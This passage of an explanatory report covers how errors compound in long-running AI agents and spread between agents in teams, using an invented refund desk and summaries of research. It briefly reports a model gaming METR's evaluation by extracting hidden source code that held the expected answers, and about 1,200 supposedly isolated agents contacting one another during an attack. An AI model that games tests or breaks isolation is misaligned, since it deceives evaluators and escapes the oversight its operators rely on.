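However, the check could introduce errors of its own. If it also turned one correct result in a hundred into a wrong one, only 30% of 100-step runs would be flawless, fewer than with no check. A second check may also catch fewer extra errors than the shop expects. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if both relied on the same out-of-date order file and so missed the same errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM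 Agents*, therefore recommend measuring how often a second check misses the errors that got past the first.

### Where the formula goes wrong

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" and treats it as a starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It can overestimate or underestimate how much errors build up.

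Some errors are harmless, and agents repair others. If the agent misspells a surname, finds no order and searches again, the customer never notices. The formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, but the shop needs to know the chance of a correct result, which may be much higher. If half of the agent's errors were harmless or repaired later, 61% of its 100-step runs would end with a correct result instead of 37%.

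Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine out of ten 100-step jobs and gets one step in ten wrong on the other. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but 90% of its runs are flawless and the rest contain about ten errors each. *The Horizon Gap* similarly describes real outcomes as either fine or badly derailed, and adds that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. *World Model Science* (2026) found that errors in an agent's picture of its situation were correlated over time and came in cascades, and that longer runs allowed larger cascades.

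The formula also does not account for where in the run an error occurs. In the invented recall, an error in issuing a refund affects only that refund, but a wrong batch number noted during the preparatory steps could make all 80 refunds wrong. If every preparatory error did so, the average recall would contain about 15 wrong refunds, compared with about one if every error in the run affected only one refund. Checking only the 20 preparatory steps would reduce the average to about 4, while checking only the 80 refunds would leave it at about 15. The shop should therefore check the results that later steps depend on, even if producing them is a small part of the work.

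### Errors that stay in the agent's record

The agent rereads its record at each step, so a past error might also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn they named a word whose number the model had to look up and add to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

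To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models performed well after a long series of correct answers, but planted errors reduced their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors "self-conditioning" and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

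Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their training may have favored correct results over likely text, or it may have helped that their earlier reasoning was not in their input. For models without the mode, deleting earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

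Despite this result, reasoning models may still be prone to contamination, the reuse of a wrong result that the agent has kept. The experiment counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the total it started from was wrong, so a model could score well by treating each addition as a separate problem. But the recall agent has to use the batch number it noted earlier, and if that number is wrong, even careful reasoning will lead it to refund the wrong customers.

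Later work also suggests that the type of step matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same family of models on an easier task, adding one to a written counter, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had not. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested newer commercial models on spatial reasoning puzzles with mistaken earlier answers in the conversation. If such mistakes lowered a model's accuracy only on puzzles it already tended to get wrong, its accuracy with and without them would be strongly correlated across puzzles. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so an agent that has done well on a type of case may still do badly once the conversation contains a mistake. These models were released before July 2026, and an employer should repeat the experiment on the agent it uses.

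Studies of more realistic work show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy per step of agents making business decisions fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that the agents rarely recovered after an error. However, the later steps may have been harder. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail more because the agent can't detect its first error, and so never undoes it, than because errors are frequent. If that is right, helping the agent find that error will improve reliability more than slightly reducing its error rate.

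### How errors develop in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of question-answering tasks. Teams of agents produced all the runs, but in 71 the error first appeared in something a single agent also has, such as its plan, its notes or its beliefs about the task. The researchers distinguish seven ways errors persist or grow, and one run can show several.

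| Dynamic | What happens | Example from the invented recall | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | Every extra step is another chance to go wrong | The agent mistypes one of the 80 refunds | 38 |
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it | It looks up orders with the wrong batch number | 74 |
| Drift | The agent departs from its goal, plan or rules | It starts refunding toasters as well | 36 |
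| Cascade | One error affects several later events | The wrong batch number leads to wrong refunds, emails and stock records | 23 |
| External impact | Effects remain after the agent's own state is restored | The money has already reached customers | 0 |
| Observability debt | The record lacks the links needed to find the cause | The log doesn't show where the batch number came from | 44 |
| Resource exhaustion | The run exceeds its time or budget | The agent searches for a missing order until time runs out | 18 |

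The compounding formula covers only repeated exposure, but contamination was almost twice as common. The study illustrates contamination with a run from a simulated software company. An agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, and nobody restored the account's name. The zero for external impact reflects the choice of runs, since in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

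In the larger of the two collections, the typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In a 100-step recall, an error at step 18 would not show in the output until about step 85. Evidence against the error was often available much earlier. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Even when an agent noticed a problem and changed its plan, it usually kept the belief that had caused the problem, and no response fully removed the error.

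The study also judged which controls could have reached each error:

- An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have reached the error in 74% of runs. In the recall, it might notice that the supplier's letter gives a different batch number.
- A written statement of the task, with its limits and the evidence required, could have reached 67%. It would rule out refunds for toasters.
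- Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting could have reached 43%, for example by looking up the batch again before the first payment.
- A rule for stopping runs that make no progress could have reached 40%.
- A requirement to record the source of every stored fact could have reached 38%. It was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other, mostly because it would have blocked facts the agent had made up.

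Human review could have reached about a third. Restoring the agent to a state saved just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have made the same error again.

These figures are less certain than they look. Claude, a language model, read and labelled the runs, and the researchers have not reported how well people agree with its labels. It did place the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs they could compare. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The study includes only failed runs, so it can show how they go wrong but not how often runs fail.

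### Succeeding half the time and 80% of the time

Counting steps makes agents hard to compare, because one agent may do in one step what another does in five. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, meaning it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. To estimate this horizon, METR runs an agent on more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve relating its success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

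The two horizons can differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists horizons of at least 16 hours and about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group. An employer who reads only the first figure might delegate a two-day job that the agent would fail about half the time.

If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, as in the compounding formula, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. A figure of 3 hours suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR found this with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a job again therefore helps with only some tasks.

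Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, such as clerical work where mishandling one recall in five would be unacceptable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Assuming a constant risk of failure per hour, an 80% horizon of 3 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes, but this rough extrapolation can't replace testing.

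METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. In January, METR (2026) had already noted that the set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, which makes their limit hard to measure. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

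METR has published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds models weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Because that figure is third-hand, it is better evidence that time horizons are still growing than of their exact length.

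All the horizons in METR's tracker also come from tidy tasks, mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents succeed less often on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task an agent can handle at work. The benchmarks and the workplace data cover different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how large the gap is, but it does support his advice to prefer data from real use.

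A refund desk also differs from these tasks because its refunds don't depend on one another. METR would not count a thousand independent one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. The 600 separate refunds are one short task repeated 600 times, while the recall is a single long task.

### Estimating the numbers from an agent's logs

An employer can measure most of these quantities on its own work. For every step, the log should include what the agent read, what it did, what it stored, where each stored fact came from, and which version of the model and instructions it used. Someone has to read a random sample of runs, including successful ones, and mark the errors. Software can help but shouldn't do this alone, because Wang, Wen and colleagues report that the best automated method tested on one of their collections found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

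Suppose the invented shop has the agent do 200 jobs of 100 steps each with payments switched off, including recalls and compensation for late deliveries. The shop reads the logs and finds 400 errors in 20,000 steps, or 2%. At that rate, the compounding formula predicts that 13% of runs will be flawless (0.98¹⁰⁰). But when the shop counts only the first error in each run, it finds that 80 of the 200 runs had an error, so 60% were flawless.

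| Invented logs: steps | Runs without an error so far | First errors | Chance of a first error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 200 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 26–50 | 150 | 15 | 0.4% |
| 51–75 | 135 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 76–100 | 126 | 6 | 0.2% |

The last column is the hazard, the chance of a first error at a given step among runs that have had none so far. It falls here, possibly because the difficult jobs went wrong early and left the easier ones in the later rows, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the agent improves as it goes.

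The other 320 errors all came after a first error. The agent erred on about 0.6% of steps up to and including a run's first error, and on about 5.6% of steps after it. This rise could mean that earlier errors cause later ones or that some jobs are hard throughout. To find out, the shop can copy the test that Sinha and colleagues used. The shop would take saved runs, stop each one at the same point, and make two copies, one with a wrong batch number and one with the correct number. If the copy with the wrong number goes on to make more errors than the other, the planted error caused the difference. The shop should also note whether the agent ever corrects the number.

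The shop should then count how many errors end in a wrong result. If 30 of the 80 runs with errors still finish correctly, the agent's success rate is 75% (150 of 200), well above the 60% of runs that are flawless. The shop should pay particular attention to the repair rate, which can matter a lot over a long run. In a model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive.

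If a reader checks 300 steps and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which is enough to spoil most 100-step runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 steps without an error, and more if the steps come from only a few runs, because steps in the same run tend to go right or wrong together.

The shop should also record how each run ended, so that it doesn't blame the agent for other faults or credit it with answers it never gave. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 25 of one group of 58 failed runs, a content filter had stopped the agents and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The shop should record runs that reach a time limit as a separate category, because leaving them out makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

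Finally, the shop should replay some jobs several times. If the agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at the same recall, three attempts picked at random from those ten will all be successes only 47% of the time, but will always include at least one success. A vendor may advertise the second figure, known as pass@k. The first, written passᵏ, is more relevant to a shop that lets its agent act in real time, because the shop can't choose the best of three attempts after the money has gone out.

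## Tracing how an error spreads between agents

An agent that notes down a wrong batch number spoils its own later steps, and when several agents share a task, the error can also spread to the others. Suppose the invented shop now splits each refund between a supervisor and four workers. One worker looks up the order, one reads the returns policy, one examines the photographs and one makes the payment. The policy worker opens an old document and reports that customers have fourteen days to complain, when they actually have thirty. The supervisor passes this on, the photograph worker skips every picture sent after day fourteen, and the payment worker refuses valid claims.

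How far an error spreads depends partly on the topology, or which agents receive which other agents' output. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a supervisor exchanges messages with worker agents that don't message each other directly. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

### A model of adoption

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or depends on it. For example, a payment agent that refuses a refund on day twenty because of the false fourteen-day deadline has adopted the claim, even if it never mentions a deadline. An agent that quotes the deadline in order to reject it has not adopted the claim.

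The agents work in rounds, and the model updates each agent's probability of having adopted the claim after every round:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. Together these ones and zeros form a matrix, A, which describes the topology.
- β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
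- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for example because it checks an outside source or corrects itself.
- ∏ⱼ means multiplying the bracketed term for every agent j.

The first half of the formula covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second half covers agents that newly adopt it. The product is the chance that no upstream neighbour passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. If β is 0.3, an agent that reads one neighbour that holds the claim has a 30% chance of adopting it in that round, and an agent that reads two has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²).

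While few agents hold the claim, adoption eventually grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, meaning the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is also the factor by which the number of routes through the team eventually multiplies with each extra step. In a star with four workers and two-way links, a message can go from the supervisor to any worker, but from a worker it can only go back to the supervisor. The number of routes therefore multiplies by four every two steps, which is a factor of two per step, so ρ(A) is 2.

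A claim spreads at first if the growth factor, 1 − δ + βρ(A), is above 1, which happens when βρ(A) exceeds δ. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the factor for the invented refund team is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.5. If the supervisor has a 2% chance of holding the false deadline and each worker has a 1% chance, those chances rise to about 3% and 1.5% after one round. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to adopt the claim, and average adoption here levels off at about 75%.

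| Invented team of five, β = 0.3, δ = 0.1 | ρ(A) | Growth factor per round | Value of β needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 2.1 | Above 0.025 |
| Star with two-way links | 2 | 1.5 | Above 0.05 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.9 | No value is enough |

The last row is misleading if read as a guarantee. No agent in a one-way chain reads anything from further down, so an error can't circulate and reinforce itself, but it can still travel down the chain once, which may be enough to reach the agent that makes the payment. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a five-agent chain, they estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005, meaning agents nearly always passed the claim on and hardly ever dropped it. They describe their threshold as a heuristic for early analysis and warn against using it to certify a system as safe.

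The fitted curves closely followed the observed spread in all the topologies tested. But the text planted for this test was a random codeword with no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it as false. The test therefore supports the model as a description of how text moves through a team, but provides little evidence about how often agents correct real mistakes.

### Planted errors in six frameworks

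Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test on teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). At the start of the work, they put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in one agent's instructions. With five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. With the sixth, LangChain, which connected the agents in a chain, average adoption reached 89%. The notice spread one agent at a time in the chains, reached the workers as soon as the supervisor adopted it in the stars, and reached nearly every agent within three steps in the meshes.

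Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but the error still spread. The way the teams passed information may explain why. In the LangChain team, the reviewer saw only the work of earlier agents, who had already treated the notice as true. A reviewer in that position can confirm that the documents agree but miss an error they all share. At the refund desk, a reviewer that compares a refusal letter with the policy worker's summary will find fourteen days in both. It has to open the current policy to catch the error.

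These results are probably close to a worst case, because an agent has more reason to accept a statement in its own instructions than a remark from a colleague. But companies do leave outdated statements in instructions, and the shop could easily do so after changing its returns policy.

How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two star-shaped teams, an error that began with the supervisor reached 100% adoption. An error that began with a worker reached 9.7% in the team built with LangGraph and 15.9% in the one built with CrewAI. The direction of this difference fits the model, in which four workers read the supervisor's output but only the supervisor reads each worker's. In the invented team, an error has an average of 2.1 holders after one round if it starts with the supervisor, and 1.2 if it starts with a worker. Given enough rounds, however, both cases reach the same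 level in the model. Either the real jobs ended before the workers' errors could spread, or the supervisors rejected workers' claims more often than workers rejected the supervisors' claims.

The shop should therefore be most careful about what its supervisor reads and sends. A wrong deadline in the supervisor's standing instructions is more dangerous than the same mistake in one worker's notes.

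Xie and colleagues also measured what happens when a correction comes late. The team had built up 1.0 "polluted rounds" of work containing the error before a correction at the second step, 2.9 before one at the fourth, and 3.9 before one at the sixth. This measure rises with delay almost by definition and doesn't show whether the correction worked, but it gives an idea of how much work someone has to redo. If the shop corrects the deadline after six messages, it also has to withdraw the photograph worker's report and the refusal letter. Whether anyone can do so before a customer loses money depends on how quickly the team acts.

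Groups of agents can be much larger than these test teams. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact during the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that about 700 had taken part. An employer should therefore use message logs and shared files to work out how a team's agents are connected, since the design diagram may omit some connections.

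### What the amplification figures measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web research, office work and software engineering. All the configurations for a task had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

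| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Separately, and a final step joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | By debating with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | Under a supervisor, with some messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
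| Centralised | Under a supervisor | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

The 17-fold amplification figure for independent agents is an estimate, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. For whole tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failures to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio in the table is similar, since independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%.

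The figure of 17.2 also doesn't measure errors passing from one agent to another, because independent agents never read one another's work. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check before the final step combines the outputs. They attribute the lower figure of 4.4 to a supervisor, which can catch some mistakes before that step.

They then ran a regression to see which features of a system predict its performance. Amplification had no significant effect after accounting for the other features (p = 0.658, above the usual threshold of 0.05). It seemed to do more harm on tasks where a single agent already performed well (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer significant after correcting for testing 19 effects at once.

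The regression is not strong evidence that amplification is harmless, either. It used one amplification score for each arrangement, so the 260 configurations contained only five different values. With so few values, it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the arrangements, such as the number of turns. An employer shouldn't choose one arrangement over another because their amplification scores are 4.4 and 17.2.

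The type of task made a much clearer difference. On financial analysis, centralised teams averaged 0.631, which was 80.8% higher than the single-agent average of 0.349. On a planning task set in the video game Minecraft, independent teams averaged 0.170, which was 70.0% lower than the single-agent average of 0.568. Across all tasks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

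Logs from the two tasks help explain the gap. In the financial task, three agents could separately read the regulatory news, go through company filings and assess the effects on operations, and a supervisor then combined their findings. In the planning task, a single agent needed three turns to make a wall, one each to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents. The first two agents were unnecessary, and the messages about their work used up a limited budget.

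A single refund resembles the planning task, because the agent has to look up the order and check the policy before it can pay. Splitting it between five agents, as the invented shop did, adds messages without saving much work. The shop's recall is better suited to a team, since several agents could investigate different suppliers at the same time. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent scored above about 45%. The exact threshold may not apply to other work, but the shop's agent finished 75% of its test jobs correctly, so the shop should ask for evidence that a team would do better before replacing it.

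### When agents correct one another

A second agent can also remove errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked one another's work, through a supervisor or by debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of facts established earlier, omitting them in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents.

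These reductions are consistent with the amplification figure of 4.4 for centralised teams because the two measure different things. A team can waste a lot of effort on misunderstandings and still make fewer false statements.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased as answers passed down a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, on ten subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 against reference facts, with higher scores meaning weaker support. In chains of three, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

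Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 at the same time. Later agents seem to have removed or weakened many unsupported claims and lost a little correct information. Because the hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer, an agent can lower it by deleting a doubtful claim without finding out what is true. Deleting doubtful claims may be acceptable in an encyclopaedia article, but a refund team that deletes a doubtful delivery date still needs the correct date to decide on the refund.

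Most of the teams in *From Spark to Fire* came to accept the false notice, while errors shrank in these chains. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A language model is trained on a lot of text about DNA, so it can often recognise a false statement about it, but its training doesn't cover where a particular company keeps its data. Likewise, the shop's supervisor might notice that a kettle can't weigh forty kilograms, but a fourteen-day returns deadline is plausible. In the adoption model, δ would be fairly high for the kettle's weight and close to zero for the returns deadline.

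The shop can use this distinction to decide what to check. It should list the facts it can confirm only from its own records, such as deadlines, delivery dates, prices and earlier refunds, and make agents look them up again before acting on another agent's message.

### Why a reviewer may share the error

Two checks that rely on the same order file miss the same errors, and so can two agents built on the same model, because they learned from the same data and are likely to resolve an ambiguity in the same way. If the shop's policy says "within thirty days of delivery" and the model counts the delivery day as day one, a reviewer built on it will probably do the same. Both agents would then refuse a customer who is on time. A reviewer may also repeat an agent's error because it read that agent's reasoning before examining the claim.

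Suppose the shop has three agents decide each difficult claim and follows the majority. Each agent is wrong on 10% of these claims. How much voting helps depends on how often the agents are wrong on the same claims.

| Invented vote between three agents | Majority is wrong | Unanimous decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No shared cause of error | 2.8% | About 1 in 730 |
| Half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause | 5.8% | About 1 in 17 |
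| All errors are shared | 10% | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, 5% of the claims mislead all three agents, so even if the shop added a hundred more agents of the same kind, the majority would still be wrong at least 5% of the time. Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence that a decision is right. A manager may feel sure of a decision when all three agents agree, even though one in 17 of these unanimous decisions is wrong.

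In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that an error lowers a team's accuracy more when all its agents receive it. They built six kinds of team to answer questions that required facts from several documents, and ran every agent in a team on the same model. In some runs they put an error in the material that all the agents received, and in others they gave it to only one agent. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the error.

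This comparison shows that a team can often absorb one member's mistake and still be vulnerable to a mistake in a common source, such as the shop's order file. It doesn't isolate the effect of using one model, because a shared error also reaches more agents.

There is little evidence that combining different models in a team reduces the errors its agents share. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Those with a supervisor scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Those without a supervisor scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. Because the mixed teams combined stronger and weaker models, the results can't show whether two equally good models from different developers would share fewer errors.

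Giving the reviewer different evidence is more dependable. A reviewer that queries the delivery company's records can catch a wrong date in the order file even if it runs on the same model as the agent. For deadlines, the shop can use ordinary code that subtracts one date from another. If someone has written the rule correctly, the code can't repeat a language model's misreading.

The shop can also measure how many of its agent's mistakes a reviewer repeats. It could take 50 claims that the agent decided wrongly and have each candidate reviewer decide them without seeing the agent's answers. If a reviewer on the same model repeats 30 of the mistakes and one on another model repeats 15, the second is the better choice for this work. The shop should add some claims that the agent got right, so that a reviewer can't do well by objecting to everything.

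### Predicting the spread from local measurements

Placing a check requires knowing more than the topology, because agents respond differently to a wrong input. One worker may copy it while another looks it up and corrects it. With REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), Yu and colleagues measure these responses one agent at a time and combine them into a prediction for the whole team.

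The method starts by running the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an added error. A language model then compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how a change upstream alters what an agent reads, and how a change in what it reads alters what it writes. They then multiply these responses along each route from the error to the final answer and add up the routes:

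ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

Here z is the change the error makes where it starts, and B describes how that change enters the agents' inputs. M contains the agents' responses to their inputs. W carries a change across one link to the next agent's output, so W² covers routes of two links, and L is the number of links in the longest route. The identity matrix I leaves a change as it is, which covers the case where the error starts at the final agent. C selects the final answer, and ŷ is the predicted change in it.

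With a single kind of error, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a wrong date reaches the invented shop's order worker and policy worker. The order worker passes on 90% of a change in its input, and the policy worker 30%. Each supplies half of what the supervisor reads, and the supervisor passes on 80% of any change. The predicted change in the supervisor's decision is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 through the order worker plus 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 through the policy worker, or 0.48.

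| Invented check, which halves one agent's response | Predicted change in the decision |
|---|---|
| No check | 0.48 |
| Policy worker | 0.42 |
| Order worker | 0.30 |
| Supervisor | 0.24 |

If the shop can add only one check, it should check the supervisor. If that would delay every refund too much, the order worker is the next best choice. Checking the policy worker would achieve little.

REPA predicted the order of the effects well. Across the three models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simpler method that predicted the final change directly from the initial error averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. The shop could use such a method to compare possible places to add a check, but not to forecast how many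 refunds will go wrong.

A related calculation helps find where an error began. The agent whose work deteriorates most isn't necessarily at fault, since it may have received bad material. At the refund desk, for example, the payment worker's output might change most, from paying to refusing, when the fault lies with the policy worker. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the deterioration that an agent's upstream neighbours would explain and look for the largest remainder. When they disabled one agent on purpose, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent with the largest change.

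They also tested whether repairs to the chosen agent worked. After disabling some agents' instructions, they restored the instructions of only one. When REPA chose which one, accuracy recovered from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an intact team. In another test, they gave relevant documents to one agent that REPA had selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a team with no documents, using 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Giving the documents to every agent used many more tokens and was about as accurate on two of the models, but clearly more accurate on the third.

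These experiments placed instructions and documents, not reviewers. The shop could reasonably use the same measurements to place a reviewer, but it would have to test that approach. All three models were from the Qwen family, the tasks were question-answering, and the teams had fixed connections. In the prediction tests, the model that scored the changes also received notes about the added error. It was told not to treat them as evidence, but they may still have influenced its scores.

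The basic procedure is still practical for an employer. The shop can extend the planted-error test it used on a single agent by planting a wrong deadline and recording which agents pass it on. Yu and colleagues found that estimates for each agent became much steadier by about 100 measurements, and they use that number as their default.

### Filtering messages between agents

A check between agents can stop a false claim before the next agent reads it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits every message into separate claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed facts. It lets supported claims through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request for a rewrite.

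Many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted. In its fastest setting, the filter labels these as uncertain and passes them on. In the balanced setting, it verifies those from agents in influential positions, such as supervisors. In the strict setting, it verifies all of them. The record also stores where each claim came from.

The researchers tested the filter on three frameworks by planting false claims on purpose, and compared it with other safeguards.

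| Safeguard | Result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| A guard blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

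Self-review did worst, as one would expect when the reviewer shares everything with the author. The guard that blocked whole messages kept most results free of the false claim, but the teams rarely finished their work, because blocking a message also removes the correct information in it. An employer who measured only the first column would greatly overestimate how useful this guard is.

The strict setting used nearly twice as many tokens as the balanced one but improved the results by only one or two percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from concentrating on supervisors and other influential agents, which is consistent with the earlier finding that errors starting with a supervisor spread furthest. Some tests had weaker results than the averages. In one with a star-shaped team, the fast setting kept only 58% of results free of the false claim.

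Detecting a false claim barely helped unless the filter also stopped it. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking and rewriting, 3% of results were free of the claim, compared with 2% with no safeguard. At the refund desk, a logged warning that the deadline looks wrong won't help if the payment worker still receives the message.

The filter also didn't bring the spread below the adoption model's threshold. In the star-shaped team, the fast setting reduced the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, which lowered early growth from about 65% a round to about 12%. Final adoption fell from 80% to 18%, largely because the job ended before the claim could spread further. The same claim would have many more rounds to spread in a team that works for days, so a filter that performs well on short jobs needs a separate test on long ones.

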